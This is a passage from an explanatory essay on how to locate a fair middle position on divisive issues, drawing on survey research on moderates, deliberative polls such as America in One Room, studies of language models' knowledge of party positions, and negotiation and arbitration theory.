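| Gun control | 30% | 30% | Moderate policy |
| Health care | 28% | 40% | Moderate policy |
| Immigration | 9% | 62% | Typical Republican policy |
| Taxes | 5% | 63% | Typical Democratic policy |

On gun control and health care, a good number of people seem to hold a middle position. On taxes, only one person in twenty chose the policy between the parties' positions. On immigration, the strictest policy on offer was by far the most popular choice, with 29%, even though the average answer of about 4.7 sounds like a mild preference for restriction.

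Some of the extreme answers are surely mistakes. People who click at random on a seven-point scale will land beyond the parties four times out of seven, so carelessness might explain most of the 45%. But people also seem to have real views on each issue that their general ideology doesn't explain. Broockman tested this by asking 515 people the same questions again a month or two later. If they had only a general ideology and made a lot of mistakes in applying it, their answer on guns should have predicted their later answer on guns about as badly as it predicted their later answer on taxes. The average correlation was 0.56 for the same issue and only 0.13 for different issues. Broockman still says it's too soon to overturn the conventional view on the basis of one set of questions.

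### The delegate paradox

If voters have mixed views, a politician who represents them faithfully can look like an extremist. Ahler and Broockman's *The Delegate Paradox* shows this with five real survey respondents from the district of Adam Schiff, the California Democrat. The survey asked how they would have voted on five bills from 2009, including the economic stimulus and Obama's health care reform. Three of the five took the liberal side on four bills, and the other two took it on three, so each looked a bit left of centre. But they dissented on different bills, so there was a liberal majority on every one, and a politician who followed the majority would have voted liberal on all five.

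Schiff voted for all five bills, agreeing with the majority each time, but on an ideological scale he looked far more extreme than any of the five people. A more moderate representative could have got closer to them on the scale by voting against the stimulus, but that vote would have pleased two of them and displeased the other three.

Ahler and Broockman repeated the exercise for the whole House of Representatives, using 40 votes and about 240,000 survey responses. Imaginary members who always voted with the majority in their district would still have looked polarised, though less so than the real members, especially the Republicans. So the paradox can explain some of the gap between politicians and voters, but not all of it.

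The writer can follow the majority on each issue when the issues are bills that a legislature can pass or reject separately. This is risky for connected choices such as taxes, spending and borrowing, for the same reason it was risky for the three judges.

### The case that many moderates are real

Other political scientists think Broockman underestimates the centre. In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) analysed the answers of 285,485 Americans to large sets of yes-or-no policy questions. Their statistical method sorts people into three types: those whose views fit a single line from left to right, those with genuine views that don't fit it, and those who answer as if at random.

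The method relies on a real centrist's answers following a pattern. Given three conservative proposals, one unpopular, one with middling support and one very popular, a centrist might support only the very popular one, or that and the middling one. Someone who supports the unpopular proposal but rejects the very popular one doesn't fit on a left-right scale, even though both people have given a mix of liberal and conservative answers.

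By this method, 72.8% of people fit the line, 20.7% had genuine views that didn't fit it and 6.5% were inattentive. Fowler and colleagues conclude that most of the people who fit the line have centrist views. In one survey, the people whom the method classed as centrists were much more likely than others to reject both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15 an hour. On other questions that the method hadn't used, centrists were less likely than consistent liberals or conservatives to take positions that under 35% of the public shared. Inattentive people took such positions most often, and Fowler and colleagues suggest that this may explain Broockman's different result. But if only 6.5% of people answer at random, they can't account for most of the 45% who went beyond the parties.

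The 73% includes consistent liberals and conservatives, who fit the line almost automatically, so it isn't a count of moderates either. Among people with scores near the centre, Fowler and colleagues estimate that somewhat more than half fit the line, and nearly all the rest have mixed views. For their tables, they define moderates as the middle third of those who fit, so they chose the size of that group rather than measuring it.

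### The critique of the method

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also called *Moderates*, argue that the method counts far too many people as fitting the line because it assumes that everyone with genuine views that don't fit shares a single pattern of answers. People on the line, by contrast, can be anywhere along it, from far left to far right.

Suppose some voters are conservative on economics and liberal on social issues, while others are the opposite. A single left-right line describes both groups equally badly, but the method's category for people who don't fit the line can include only one of them. The method places the other group on the line, usually near the middle, where they count as moderates. Geometrically, the method classifies each person by whether they are closer to a line or to a point, and more people will be close to the line because it extends across more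 of the space.

To find out how much this matters, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated voters whose views they knew. One group of 5,000 had completely unrelated views on 15 different subjects. The method put about three quarters of them on the line, when it should have classed them all as people who don't fit it. It also classed these voters as moderates about twice as often as it did voters with a real ideology, although all the groups held equally many moderate views. In another simulation, they gave everyone the same underlying type and kept only the correlations between questions from the real surveys. The method still found about the same share of people on the line.

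This is a serious problem for the 73%, because the method would apparently produce a similar result whether or not the three types existed. The minimum wage result is harder to dismiss, because someone who rejects both abolition and $15 has said directly that they want something in between. Broockman and Lauderdale themselves recommend asking several questions about the same issue, and asking the same people repeatedly to separate lasting views from careless answers. Other studies they cite, using different measures, suggest that a single left-right dimension explains only about 25% to 30% of the variation in people's views.

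In an APSR interview, *Conversation with Authors*, one of the researchers behind the 2023 study says the usual survey questions hide people in the middle and expects more continuous questions to reveal them. That could well be true on some issues, but Broockman used roughly this kind of question, a seven-point scale, and found plenty of people in the middle on guns and hardly any on taxes.

Newer data from campaign research also suggest mixed views, though the newsletter reporting them, Strength In Numbers (2026), is sceptical that candidates win by moving to the centre. It reports that the firm Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal political party and used a language model to group the answers. Most self-described moderates wanted a left-leaning party, a right-leaning one, one focused on the cost of living or one opposed to the political system. Few described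 a centrist party. The question was about parties, not policies, so someone who wants a party to concentrate on prices might still hold a middling view on abortion. Outside the Beltway's *On the "Moderates" in the "Middle"* quotes the same newsletter's claim that, in another dataset, under 10% of people took consistent ideological positions on five random issues. About 6% would be consistent if people chose between two sides on each issue by tossing a coin.

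Someone writing an answer needs to know how many people hold the middle position on the question at hand, and a general survey of ideology can't provide that number. They don't have to wait for political scientists to agree on how many moderates there are. Both sides of that debate accept that some people hold centrist views and that others hold a mixture of strong ones.

### Can a language model locate the middle from memory?

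A chatbot often answers without looking anything up, so to find a midpoint between two parties, it must already know roughly where each one stands. A study from November 2026 suggests that language models can be much better at putting parties in order than at estimating how far apart they are.

Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested seven models on how much eight parties in Japan and South Korea emphasised different issues. They took the correct answers from the Manifesto Project, whose trained coders record what percentage of each party's manifesto deals with each policy area. The researchers grouped these percentages into four levels, from "not a stated priority" (under 1%) to "core priority" (10% or more). They asked the models which of a country's four parties emphasised an issue most and which least, and, in separate conversations, how much a single party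 emphasised it.

| Task | Models correct | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Give one party's level | 22.4% | 37.9% |

The last column is the score for giving the same answer every time. The models did far better than that at identifying the party with the most emphasis, but answering "not a stated priority" to every question about a single party would have easily beaten them. When answers one level off also counted as correct, the models scored 58.8% and the best fixed answer scored 80.7%.

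The models mostly erred by overstating how much a party prioritized an issue. They called an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, when the true figure was 33.7%. Because they overstated most parties' priorities, the levels they assigned still put the parties in roughly the right order. Attia and Chudziak think the models learned the order from their training text, in which people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another but rarely give percentages.

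The models' accuracy rose to 95.6% when the question included the correct levels. This shows that the models could use the scale, though high accuracy is unsurprising when the question contains the answer.

The study measures how much a party writes about an issue, not which side it takes, so it is limited evidence about midpoints. A party can devote a tenth of its manifesto to welcoming immigration or to opposing it. Models may be better at judging positions. Earlier work summarised by Attia and Chudziak found that models' placements of parties closely match expert surveys, but make the extremes look milder than human coders do. If a model moves a far-right party further towards the centre than it moves a far-left one, the midpoint between them will shift to the left, and readers won't be able to tell from the answer. The study also left out the strongest models of late 2026, which might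 do better.

Still, it gives a good reason to distrust a midpoint that a model produces from memory. A midpoint depends on the distances between positions, which these models got wrong. A median needs only the order of the positions and the number of people who hold each. A model may get the order right, and it can look up the numbers in a poll or an election result. It would be safer for a chatbot to place one party's policy between two others, with a source for each, than to say that it lies halfway.

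### A procedure for finding the middle

A writer can usually do the following with published polls and each side's own arguments.

1. **List the real options.** Include the ones that people actually propose, and not just the two loudest. For a war, that means leaving and fighting fully as well as the limited war. If the question has several connected parts, list whole packages that somebody could carry out, so that nobody ends up with lower taxes, higher spending and no borrowing.

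2. **Test for a common line.** Put the options in order and say what the order measures, such as cost or the number of refugees. Then look for people who would like the supposed middle option least. If a poll asks for second and last choices, use it. Otherwise, read what each side has written about the middle option. If many of them call it worse than either alternative, the line has failed.

3. **Look at the distribution on this issue.** Find out how many people choose each option when a survey describes the options concretely. A person's general ideology won't do as a substitute, and neither will the average answer. If the only polls available ask a yes-or-no question, they can't show how many people are in between.

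4. **Only then speak of a middle.** If a fair number of people hold the position in between, give the figure. If hardly anyone holds it but it's the median on a line that most people share, say that it would probably beat each alternative in a vote, and that few people would choose it first. If the options don't fit a line, describe them and the people who support them, and don't call any of them the middle.

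## Ask what people think after hearing the other side

Ordinary polls can show how many people hold a middle position, but some will have given the question very little thought, and many will never have heard a good argument from the other side. Someone writing one answer for both camps might care more about what people would think after considering the question and hearing those arguments. A *deliberative poll* is one way to find out. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which he directs, has run more than 150 of these polls.

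Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the usual steps:

1. Researchers recruit a random sample of the public and ask for their opinions, as in any other poll, before telling them anything about the issues.
2. The participants receive briefing papers with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree with each other checks the papers for accuracy and balance.
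3. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and discuss the proposals in randomly assigned small groups. Moderators try to cover the arguments on both sides without hinting at their own views.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to panels of experts who hold competing views.
5. Everyone answers the original questions again on a confidential questionnaire.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without the briefing papers or the discussions.

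Some similar events, such as citizens' juries, ask participants to agree on a recommendation. A deliberative poll doesn't, and its moderators don't allow votes or shows of hands along the way. The questionnaires will show any agreement people have reached, and nobody has a reason to fake it. When a group has to agree, someone may give in on Sunday afternoon just so that everyone can finish, and a unanimous recommendation would hide the fact that they hadn't changed their mind.

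The discussion seems to be necessary. According to Fishkin and colleagues, earlier experiments that tested the parts of the process separately found little or no change of opinion among people who only received the information.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States met in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. All but three stayed to the end, and a control group of 844 answered the questionnaires at home. The participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

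Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15% of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most people in each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme members.

One of the 26 proposals was to reduce the number of refugees allowed to resettle in the US. Before the weekend, Democrats gave it an average of 3.30 and Republicans 7.05. The midpoint between the parties was 5.18, so a writer who split the difference would have reported lukewarm support for admitting fewer refugees. Afterwards the Democratic average was 2.39 and the Republican average 4.72. On average, both parties now opposed the cut, and the midpoint had dropped to 3.56, close to where the Democrats had started.

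The Republicans moved much further than the Democrats, but the two sides didn't meet halfway, because both moved in the same direction. The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and the share of Democrats who opposed the idea rose from 58% to 75%.

Four of the 26 proposals show how differently such a weekend can turn out:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Midpoint | Gap |
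|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 5.18 → 3.56 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.79 → 4.46 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade pact | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 5.70 → 7.36 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 5.8 → 5.45 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

On the minimum wage, support fell in both parties, more so among Democrats. Support for the trade pact rose in both parties, and Republicans moved from opposing it to favouring it, as Democrats already did. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the parties ended slightly further apart, but the change was not statistically significant.

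The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as significant, including the trade pact, where the gap didn't shrink significantly but the parties ended on the same side. Each party moved towards the other on only six proposals, and on several of those one party barely moved. On 19 others, the averages of both parties moved in the same direction, sometimes by very little. On the last, about taxing capital gains like wages, they moved very slightly apart. So the midpoint between the parties' starting positions was usually a poor guide to where people would end up, even when they converged.

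The new midpoint, 3.56, isn't a compromise either. Nobody in Dallas agreed to it, and about a third of the Republicans still wanted fewer refugees. The scale measured how strongly people favoured a cut, not how many refugees they wanted. If one camp wants 20,000 and the other wants 100,000, the Dallas figures suggest which way opinion might move, but we can't use them to choose a number between the two.

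The people with the most extreme views came closer together on all 26 proposals. Someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or come down, so some of them would probably have come down anyway when they answered a second time. But the change was still significant on all 26 when compared with the control group, so the limits of the scale don't fully explain it.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

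People can move closer together on single proposals without coming to see the options as arranged along the same line, with one in the middle. List and colleagues tested for such a shared line using nine earlier deliberative polls, in which participants had ranked three or more options on each of thirteen issues. Most of the issues concerned electricity supply in Texas. The others were the future of the British monarchy, whether Australia should become a republic, and an airport and the sharing of tax revenue in and around New Haven, Connecticut.

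The share of people whose rankings fitted a single line rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points. The rise was greater (14.1 points) on issues that had received little public attention before the poll. On the three issues that had received a lot (the monarchy, the republic and the airport), the share did not rise on average (−0.6 points).

The participants didn't generally come to agree on the answer. List and colleagues measured agreement by squaring the share of people who ranked each option first and adding up the results. If 50% rank one option first, 30% another and 20% a third, the score is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If everyone ranks the same option first, it is 1. Agreement went up on only four of the thirteen issues, and the average score went down by 0.046. People did agree more than before about what the disagreement was about.

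On eight of the thirteen issues, the option that would have beaten each of the others in a head-to-head vote was different after the discussions. This result may matter more to someone looking for a middle option, because even a median position carefully worked out from an ordinary poll could have been one that the same people would have dropped a few days later.

To check whether people were just copying politicians' rankings, List and colleagues split the participants by how much they knew at the end. In the ten cases with suitable questions, the rise was 0.147 for the more knowledgeable half and 0.052 for the rest, which suggests that learning contributed to it. This isn't conclusive, because the two halves may have differed in other ways.

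Three issues are too few to prove that discussion never helps on famous questions. Still, immigration and abortion are more like the British monarchy than like electricity planning in Texas, because people have already heard a lot about them. On such questions, a writer shouldn't assume that more discussion would arrange opinions along a line with a sensible middle. The Dallas results don't contradict this, since people there rated each proposal separately instead of ranking alternatives.

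### Do groups push people to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to make a group more extreme in whichever direction it already leans. As Fishkin and colleagues summarise his argument, this happens because people who lean the same way mostly hear arguments for that side, and because they adjust their views to keep up with the people around them. If ten people who want somewhat fewer refugees talk among themselves, they may all go home wanting far fewer.

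Fishkin and colleagues accept that this often happens in everyday conversation, but say a deliberative poll removes much of the cause, because random assignment mixes the groups, the papers and panels present both sides' arguments, and nobody has to announce a final opinion.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, checked whether this works. They used 21 deliberative polls with 372 small groups, and looked at every combination of a group and an issue it discussed, 2,601 in all. They tested three worries:

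- **Polarisation.** The group's average moved towards the nearer end of the scale in about 45% of cases, so it moved towards the middle slightly more often than not.
- **Homogenisation.** Opinions within the group became more alike in about 60% of cases, but usually only a little. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation shrank by an average of 0.013.
- **Domination.** The group moved towards the starting position of its men, its better-educated members or its richer members in slightly fewer than half of cases.

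The averages aren't small because everybody stood still. The typical participant's opinion moved by about a fifth of the scale.

This is good evidence that the format doesn't routinely distort people's views in these ways, though it doesn't rule out pressure in particular groups. One of the researchers, Fishkin, also has an obvious interest in the method. The evidence doesn't extend to other formats. Luskin and colleagues expect more conformity where organisers ask for a consensus or a show of hands, so a writer should be more careful with a citizens' jury that reports unanimous agreement.

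The wider research is mixed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers in which about half reported more polarisation after deliberation and half reported less. In the paper's own analysis of two large online polls on technology policy, participants' opinions spread out on some questions and came together on others.

Opinions in those polls' control groups consistently converged, although the groups had only answered the same questions twice. Simply being asked again seems to make people's answers less varied. Anyone who reads that opinions converged after a discussion should therefore check for a control group, because some of the convergence might have happened anyway.

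Goyal and colleagues also measured whether people changed places in the order from most sceptical to keenest. Suppose three people's support starts at 2, 5 and 8 and ends at 4, 5 and 6. Their order hasn't changed, so they may just have drifted towards the average. If they end at 6, 4 and 5 instead, their views are just as close, but the most sceptical person has become the keenest. Participants changed places more than the control group did on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. That looks more like people reconsidering than drifting towards the average, though people can also change places because they answer carelessly.

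### Who comes, and what they read

A random sample doesn't guarantee a representative meeting, since people can decline the invitation. According to Luskin and colleagues, men, young people, the less educated and the socially marginal are especially likely to be missing from deliberative events, along with people who know or care little about the topic. Paying participants and recruiting persistently reduce the problem. A control group can't solve it, because it doesn't show whether the people who stayed home would have changed their minds in the same way.

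Some people affected by a proposal can't take part in the discussion. The Dallas sample consisted of registered voters, so it included no undocumented immigrants, although several proposals were about them. Some participants talked about their undocumented relatives or acquaintances.

The briefing papers are another possible source of bias. Organisers decide how to word each proposal, which arguments to include and which experts to invite. In Dallas, opinion moved markedly in favour of immigrants and refugees, and a sceptic could reasonably suspect that the materials were slanted. But support for a $15 minimum wage fell in both parties, and the share of Democrats who supported a government savings bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%. A simple left-wing slant wouldn't explain those results. More than 90% of participants also strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to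 influence the group.

That doesn't settle it, since people may not notice an argument that the organisers left out. A better test would be to have two teams with different politics write separate briefing papers, give each paper to half the groups, and see whether the two halves reached the same conclusions. A writer can at least read the existing briefing papers, which organisers often publish, and look for the best argument on each side.

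### A second poll with different results

In June 2025, the Stanford lab held another America in One Room weekend in Philadelphia, with 175 registered Pennsylvania voters and a control group of 502. Fishkin said in Stanford CDDRL's announcement, *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, that the participants "consistently depolarized on issues that dominate cable news narratives."

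The detailed results in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* summary for Pennsylvania are more mixed. The parties came together on whether the US should defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion, with support rising from 30% to 69% among Democrats and from 42% to 72% among Republicans. On visas for low-skilled workers, support rose from 41% to 69% among Democrats and from 9% to 29% among Republicans, so the gap between them grew from 32 points to 40. The parties almost agreed at the start on state grants to help rural hospitals hire staff, but support then rose from 89% to 97% among Democrats and fell from 83% to 72% among Republicans.

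With 175 people divided among Democrats, Republicans and independents, a few can shift a party's figure by several points, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

The proposal to admit fewer refugees was on the list again in Philadelphia, and overall support was about 43% both before and after the weekend. In Dallas, Republican support had fallen by almost half. The two samples came from different places, nearly six years apart, and the national argument about immigration had changed a lot in between. It's hard to know which of these differences mattered, but citing only the Dallas result would give a misleading impression of what happens when Americans talk about refugees.

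Newer polls have mostly been about AI. In October 2025, 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado discussed rules for automated decisions in areas such as health care and housing (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). A month later, 503 people in India and the US discussed how AI agents should be used (Meta, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, 2026). The Stanford lab planned another forum for 2026. Neither poll helps with a question about refugees, for which the Pennsylvania poll is the more recent of the two guides.

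### How long the changes last

After the weekend, people go back to their usual friends and news. Fishkin and colleagues found that only some of the Dallas poll's effects lasted. In a follow-up survey ten months later, the participants' opinions on the polarised proposals had moved much of the way back. The remaining change was no longer clearly different from the change in the control group. But more than a year after the event, the participants' voting intentions still differed sharply from the control group's.

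Another poll, held online in 2022, was about how America runs its elections. Support for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions after they leave prison rose from 50% to 65%, but had fallen to 58% about three months later, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up on democratic reform. Among Republicans, it rose from 35% to 57%, then fell to 48%. Support for auditing a random sample of ballots rose from 57% to 64% and stayed there. The follow-up focuses on changes that were still significant after three months, so it may overstate how long the effects lasted across all the questions.

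It is less of a problem that changes in opinion fade if the aim is to learn what people conclude while the arguments are fresh. A jury's verdict doesn't lose its value because the jurors later forget some of the evidence. But because the changes fade, a writer can't use the result to predict what the public will think next year, or to claim that people have permanently changed their minds.

### Putting the results into an answer

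A chatbot should present a deliberative poll as evidence about the particular group of people who took part. On refugees, it could write: "In 2019, about 500 American voters spent a weekend hearing both sides. The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democrats became more opposed to a cut. In a smaller poll in Pennsylvania in 2025, overall support for a cut didn't change." This answer gives the dates, the people and the direction of the change, and it includes the poll that found no overall change.

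"Informed people support taking in more refugees" would be much worse. It implies that anyone who disagrees is ignorant, when a third of the Dallas Republicans had heard all the arguments and still wanted a cut. In its report on a forum about chatbots, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) treats opinions that didn't shift as considered judgements too, since the people who held them had listened to the counterarguments. A sample of voters can also be wrong about a fact, however long they talk, and the reader doesn't have to defer to them on a question of values.

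The arguments that changed people's minds may be more useful to a writer than the percentages. In Dallas, Democrats who became less supportive of the $15 minimum wage worried that a single national figure didn't account for differences between local economies. An answer for someone who supports the rise could explain that concern, because it evidently persuaded people who started out on the same side. Goyal and colleagues found something similar in a third poll, of 116 groups of Americans who discussed political reform, climate and the economy. Groups moved further towards the views their members expressed when the speakers supported those views with reasons and examples. Whether an argument was new to the group made no comparable difference. The study can't prove that the reasons caused the change, but it's a sensible guide to what to include.

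For most questions, nobody has held a deliberative poll. The next best evidence is a survey that gives people a briefing and arguments on both sides before asking for their opinion. The Program for Public Consultation, which runs such surveys, lists their results separately from those of deliberative polls and ordinary polls. Writers should keep them separate too, because people who read the arguments alone at a screen haven't had to answer someone who disagrees with them.

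Without either, a chatbot might try to predict what people would conclude. Some evidence suggests that models influence people in a similar way to deliberative polls. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six language models. Most discussed proposals from earlier deliberative polls (65 in all), while a control group chatted about travel. After about ten minutes, opinions among those who discussed the proposals tended to have shifted in the same direction as in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern.

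After the chats, though, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was practically unchanged (+0.03 points on the ten-point scale). On the same questions, it had shrunk by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. Talking to a model may give people some of the information they get from a deliberative poll, but not the experience of meeting their opponents.

The experiment also measured how models affect people, not how well they predict what a roomful of people would decide. A model might do well on proposals from 2019 to 2023 partly because its training data included the published results. It wouldn't have that help on a new question, and the two refugee polls show how hard the prediction is, since even a person who knew the outcome in Dallas would probably have got Pennsylvania wrong. The record from Dallas supports a tentative guess that strongly opposed parties would end up somewhat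 closer together, but not a guess about where they would end up. The midpoint between their present positions is an especially doubtful guess.

So a chatbot shouldn't write that "after discussion, most people would accept about 60,000 refugees." It could write, "I don't know of any study of what people think about this figure after hearing both sides. Supporters of a higher number would have to address the worry about housing, and supporters of a lower one would have to say what should happen to the people turned away."

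## Build a compromise from interests instead of halving positions

A demand for 20,000 refugees can be met only by admitting 20,000 people. A worry about housing gives a writer more options, because there are several ways to relieve a housing shortage, and the other camp may not mind some of them at all. Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on management, put forward the general idea in *Constructive Conflict* (1925), which distinguishes between domination, compromise and integration. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, both sides give something up so that whatever the conflict interrupted can go on. In integration, they find a solution that gives both of them what they wanted.

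In Follett's example, set in a small room in the Harvard library, another reader wanted the window open and Follett wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. This satisfied both, because the other reader only wanted more air and Follett only wanted to avoid the north wind. Opening the first window halfway would have left Follett in a draught and given the other reader less air.

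It mattered that the next room was empty, because otherwise the two readers would have passed their problem to whoever was sitting there. Anyone designing a deal between two camps should check whether it burdens other people.

Follett also thought compromises don't last, because people who have given up part of what they wanted will later try to get the rest. Follett gave no figures for this and pointed only in general terms to industrial and international disputes. Follett thought people could achieve integration more often than they do, though not always.

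### Positions and interests

Mediators now usually put Follett's point in the terms of *Getting to Yes*, a popular guide to negotiation by Roger Fisher and William Ury. *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation* summarises a position as what someone wants and an interest as why they want it. The guide also uses the library story and, according to Wolters Kluwer's *To Mary Parker Follett*, thanks Follett in its acknowledgements for the story of "two men quarrelling in a library", although one of the two was Follett herself.

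Suppose one flatmate wants music off by 9 p.m. and the other wants to play it until 1 a.m. Those are their positions, and the midpoint is 11 p.m. But the first flatmate gets up at five on weekdays, and the second mostly wants to have friends round at weekends. If the music stops at 9 from Sunday to Thursday and at 1 on Fridays and Saturdays, both will probably be happier than with 11 p.m. every night. If the second flatmate just liked listening to music late at night, headphones might end the argument.

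None of this is visible in the two times they asked for, so someone has to ask each flatmate why they chose that time and what would be wrong with the other one. Follett's method was to find the real demand behind the stated one, then break a big disagreement into smaller parts.

### What a trade can gain

An *integrative agreement* gives both sides more than halving each issue would, by using differences in what they care about. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about two issues. Out of 100 points, Ann gives 80 to the first and 20 to the second, and Ben does the reverse. Someone who gets half of what they want on an issue gets half its points.

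| Settlement | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Halve both issues | 40 + 10 = 50 | 10 + 40 = 50 |
| Ann gets all of issue 1, Ben all of issue 2 | 80 | 80 |
| Ann gets 70% of issue 1, Ben gets the rest and all of issue 2 | 56 | 86 |

Ann and Ben would each gain 30 points by trading instead of halving, even though halving looks fair. Ann's points don't have to be worth the same as Ben's, because each of them is better off by their own measure.

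The last row shows a difficulty with Follett's advice to disclose all one's interests. If Ben learns how much Ann cares about issue 1, he can hold out for part of it as well. Ann may agree because she still does better than she would by halving, but Ben gets most of the gain. Knowing both sides' interests can help them find possible trades, but it doesn't settle how they should share the gain.

A trade also requires the two sides to have different priorities. If Ann and Ben both gave 80 points to issue 1 and 20 to issue 2, their points would total 100 under every settlement, so any gain for Ann would be an equal loss for Ben. *Resolving Conflicts Between People and Over Time in the Transformation Toward Sustainability* likewise describes compromise as the best that both sides can do when their interests are directly opposed, but an integrative agreement as better when their priorities differ.

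### Agreements that are worse for both

People often miss such trades, and they can even overlook an issue on which they want the same thing. Suppose both flatmates would like to swap bedrooms, which would also move the music further from the early riser, but each assumes the other would refuse. They may settle on 11 p.m. and keep their current rooms.

Two people with compatible interests sometimes agree on terms that are worse for both than another solution they could easily have chosen. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, call this the *lose-lose effect*. Researchers can detect it in a laboratory by giving each negotiator a private list of how many points each outcome is worth, then checking whether another deal would have given both more points. Thompson and Hrebec reviewed 32 experiments and concluded that lose-lose agreements were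 pervasive. Some people made them even after realising that their interests were compatible.

It's harder to put a reliable percentage on this. A textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *2.4 Negotiation*, cites the review for the claim that only 20% of the experiments' outcomes were integrative, but it doesn't explain what the 20% counts, so it's safer not to rely on it. Thompson (2000), in *The Mind and Heart of the Negotiator*, reports that 95% of a group of senior executives reached suboptimal outcomes in a realistic business simulation. That test is demanding, though, because a suboptimal deal can still be quite good.

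The main cause seems to be that people misjudge each other's interests. Two studies by Thompson and Hastie in *Social perception in negotiation* found that most negotiators initially expected the other person's interests to be completely opposed to their own, a belief researchers call the *fixed-pie bias*. *The Bamberg Trucking Game* explains that people who hold this belief settle for a compromise because they never look for anything better.

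People also like agreement for its own sake. *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* describes experiments in which participants chose an option that was worse for them significantly more often when it was labeled "Agreement" instead of "Option A". In a face-to-face negotiation, a substantial proportion accepted a deal worse than what they could have had by walking away. So 11 p.m. is not necessarily a good compromise just because both flatmates say yes to it.

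### Why halving rewards exaggeration

When the two sides can't agree, they sometimes ask an *arbitrator* to decide. An arbitrator hears both sides and imposes a settlement, which is generally binding, whereas a mediator helps people reach their own agreement.

Suppose a union asks for a 10% pay rise, the employer offers 2%, and everyone knows that the arbitrator always picks the midpoint. The award will be 6%. If the union asks for 20% instead, the award will rise to 11%. The employer can bring it back to 6% by proposing an 8% pay cut, but the two sides will then be 28 points apart instead of 8, and much less likely to settle by themselves.

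Follett saw something similar in a Massachusetts wage dispute. The lowest-paid women in an industry were earning about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Follett thought that nobody could seriously expect such a raise all at once, and that the employers therefore still didn't know what the women really believed they should earn.

Arbitrators have reasons to halve anyway. Bloom (1988), in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes*, points out that halving takes less work than studying the facts and may make an arbitrator look fair to both sides, which can then hire the same person again. In New Jersey's police and firefighter disputes, for example, the state gave both sides a list of seven arbitrators, and each could veto three.

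But the arbitrators can't all have been halving mechanically. If they had been, Bloom argues, both sides would always have made extreme offers and every dispute would have gone to arbitration. Fewer than a third of disputes did, and the final offers were typically only a few percentage points apart.

### Final-offer arbitration

One remedy is *final-offer arbitration*, in which each side submits one last offer and the arbitrator must pick one of them, not something in between. Dworkin (1977), in *Final Position Arbitration and Intertemporal Compromise*, credits the idea to Carl Stevens, who proposed it in 1966.

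Suppose the arbitrator thinks 6% would be fair. If the union asks for 9% and the employer offers 4%, the employer wins, because 4 is closer to 6. The union would have won by asking for 7%. Since neither side knows exactly what the arbitrator thinks, each has to weigh a better award against a smaller chance of getting it. A cautious union will ask for less, a cautious employer will offer more, and they may get close enough to settle.

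If an arbitrator must choose one side's final offer and the offers are far apart, both choices can be bad. With offers of 0% and 14%, an arbitrator who thinks 7% is right has to make an award that is wrong by 7 points. In a dispute over several issues, an arbitrator who has to accept one side's whole package may let through an unreasonable demand on pensions along with a sensible one on pay. If the arbitrator chooses issue by issue, each side can win some of them, which brings back much of the splitting. Iowa tried to reduce the risk of extreme awards by adding a third option, the recommendation of a neutral person.

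An arbitrator who must choose one side's final offer can still split the difference over time by ruling for the union one year and the employer the next. The trade that would have suited both sides best might also be missing from both offers.

Public employers and unions have settled more often under final-offer rules than under conventional arbitration. In laboratory experiments, however, people typically settle only about half the time with either kind of arbitration, less often than when they have no arbitrator.

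### Do arbitrators really split the difference?

An award halfway between two offers doesn't prove that the arbitrator halved them. Farber (1981), in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*, argues that the two sides may base their offers on the award they expect. If both expect about 6%, the union may ask for 8% and the employer may offer 4%. An arbitrator who then awards 6% without considering either offer will appear to have split the difference.

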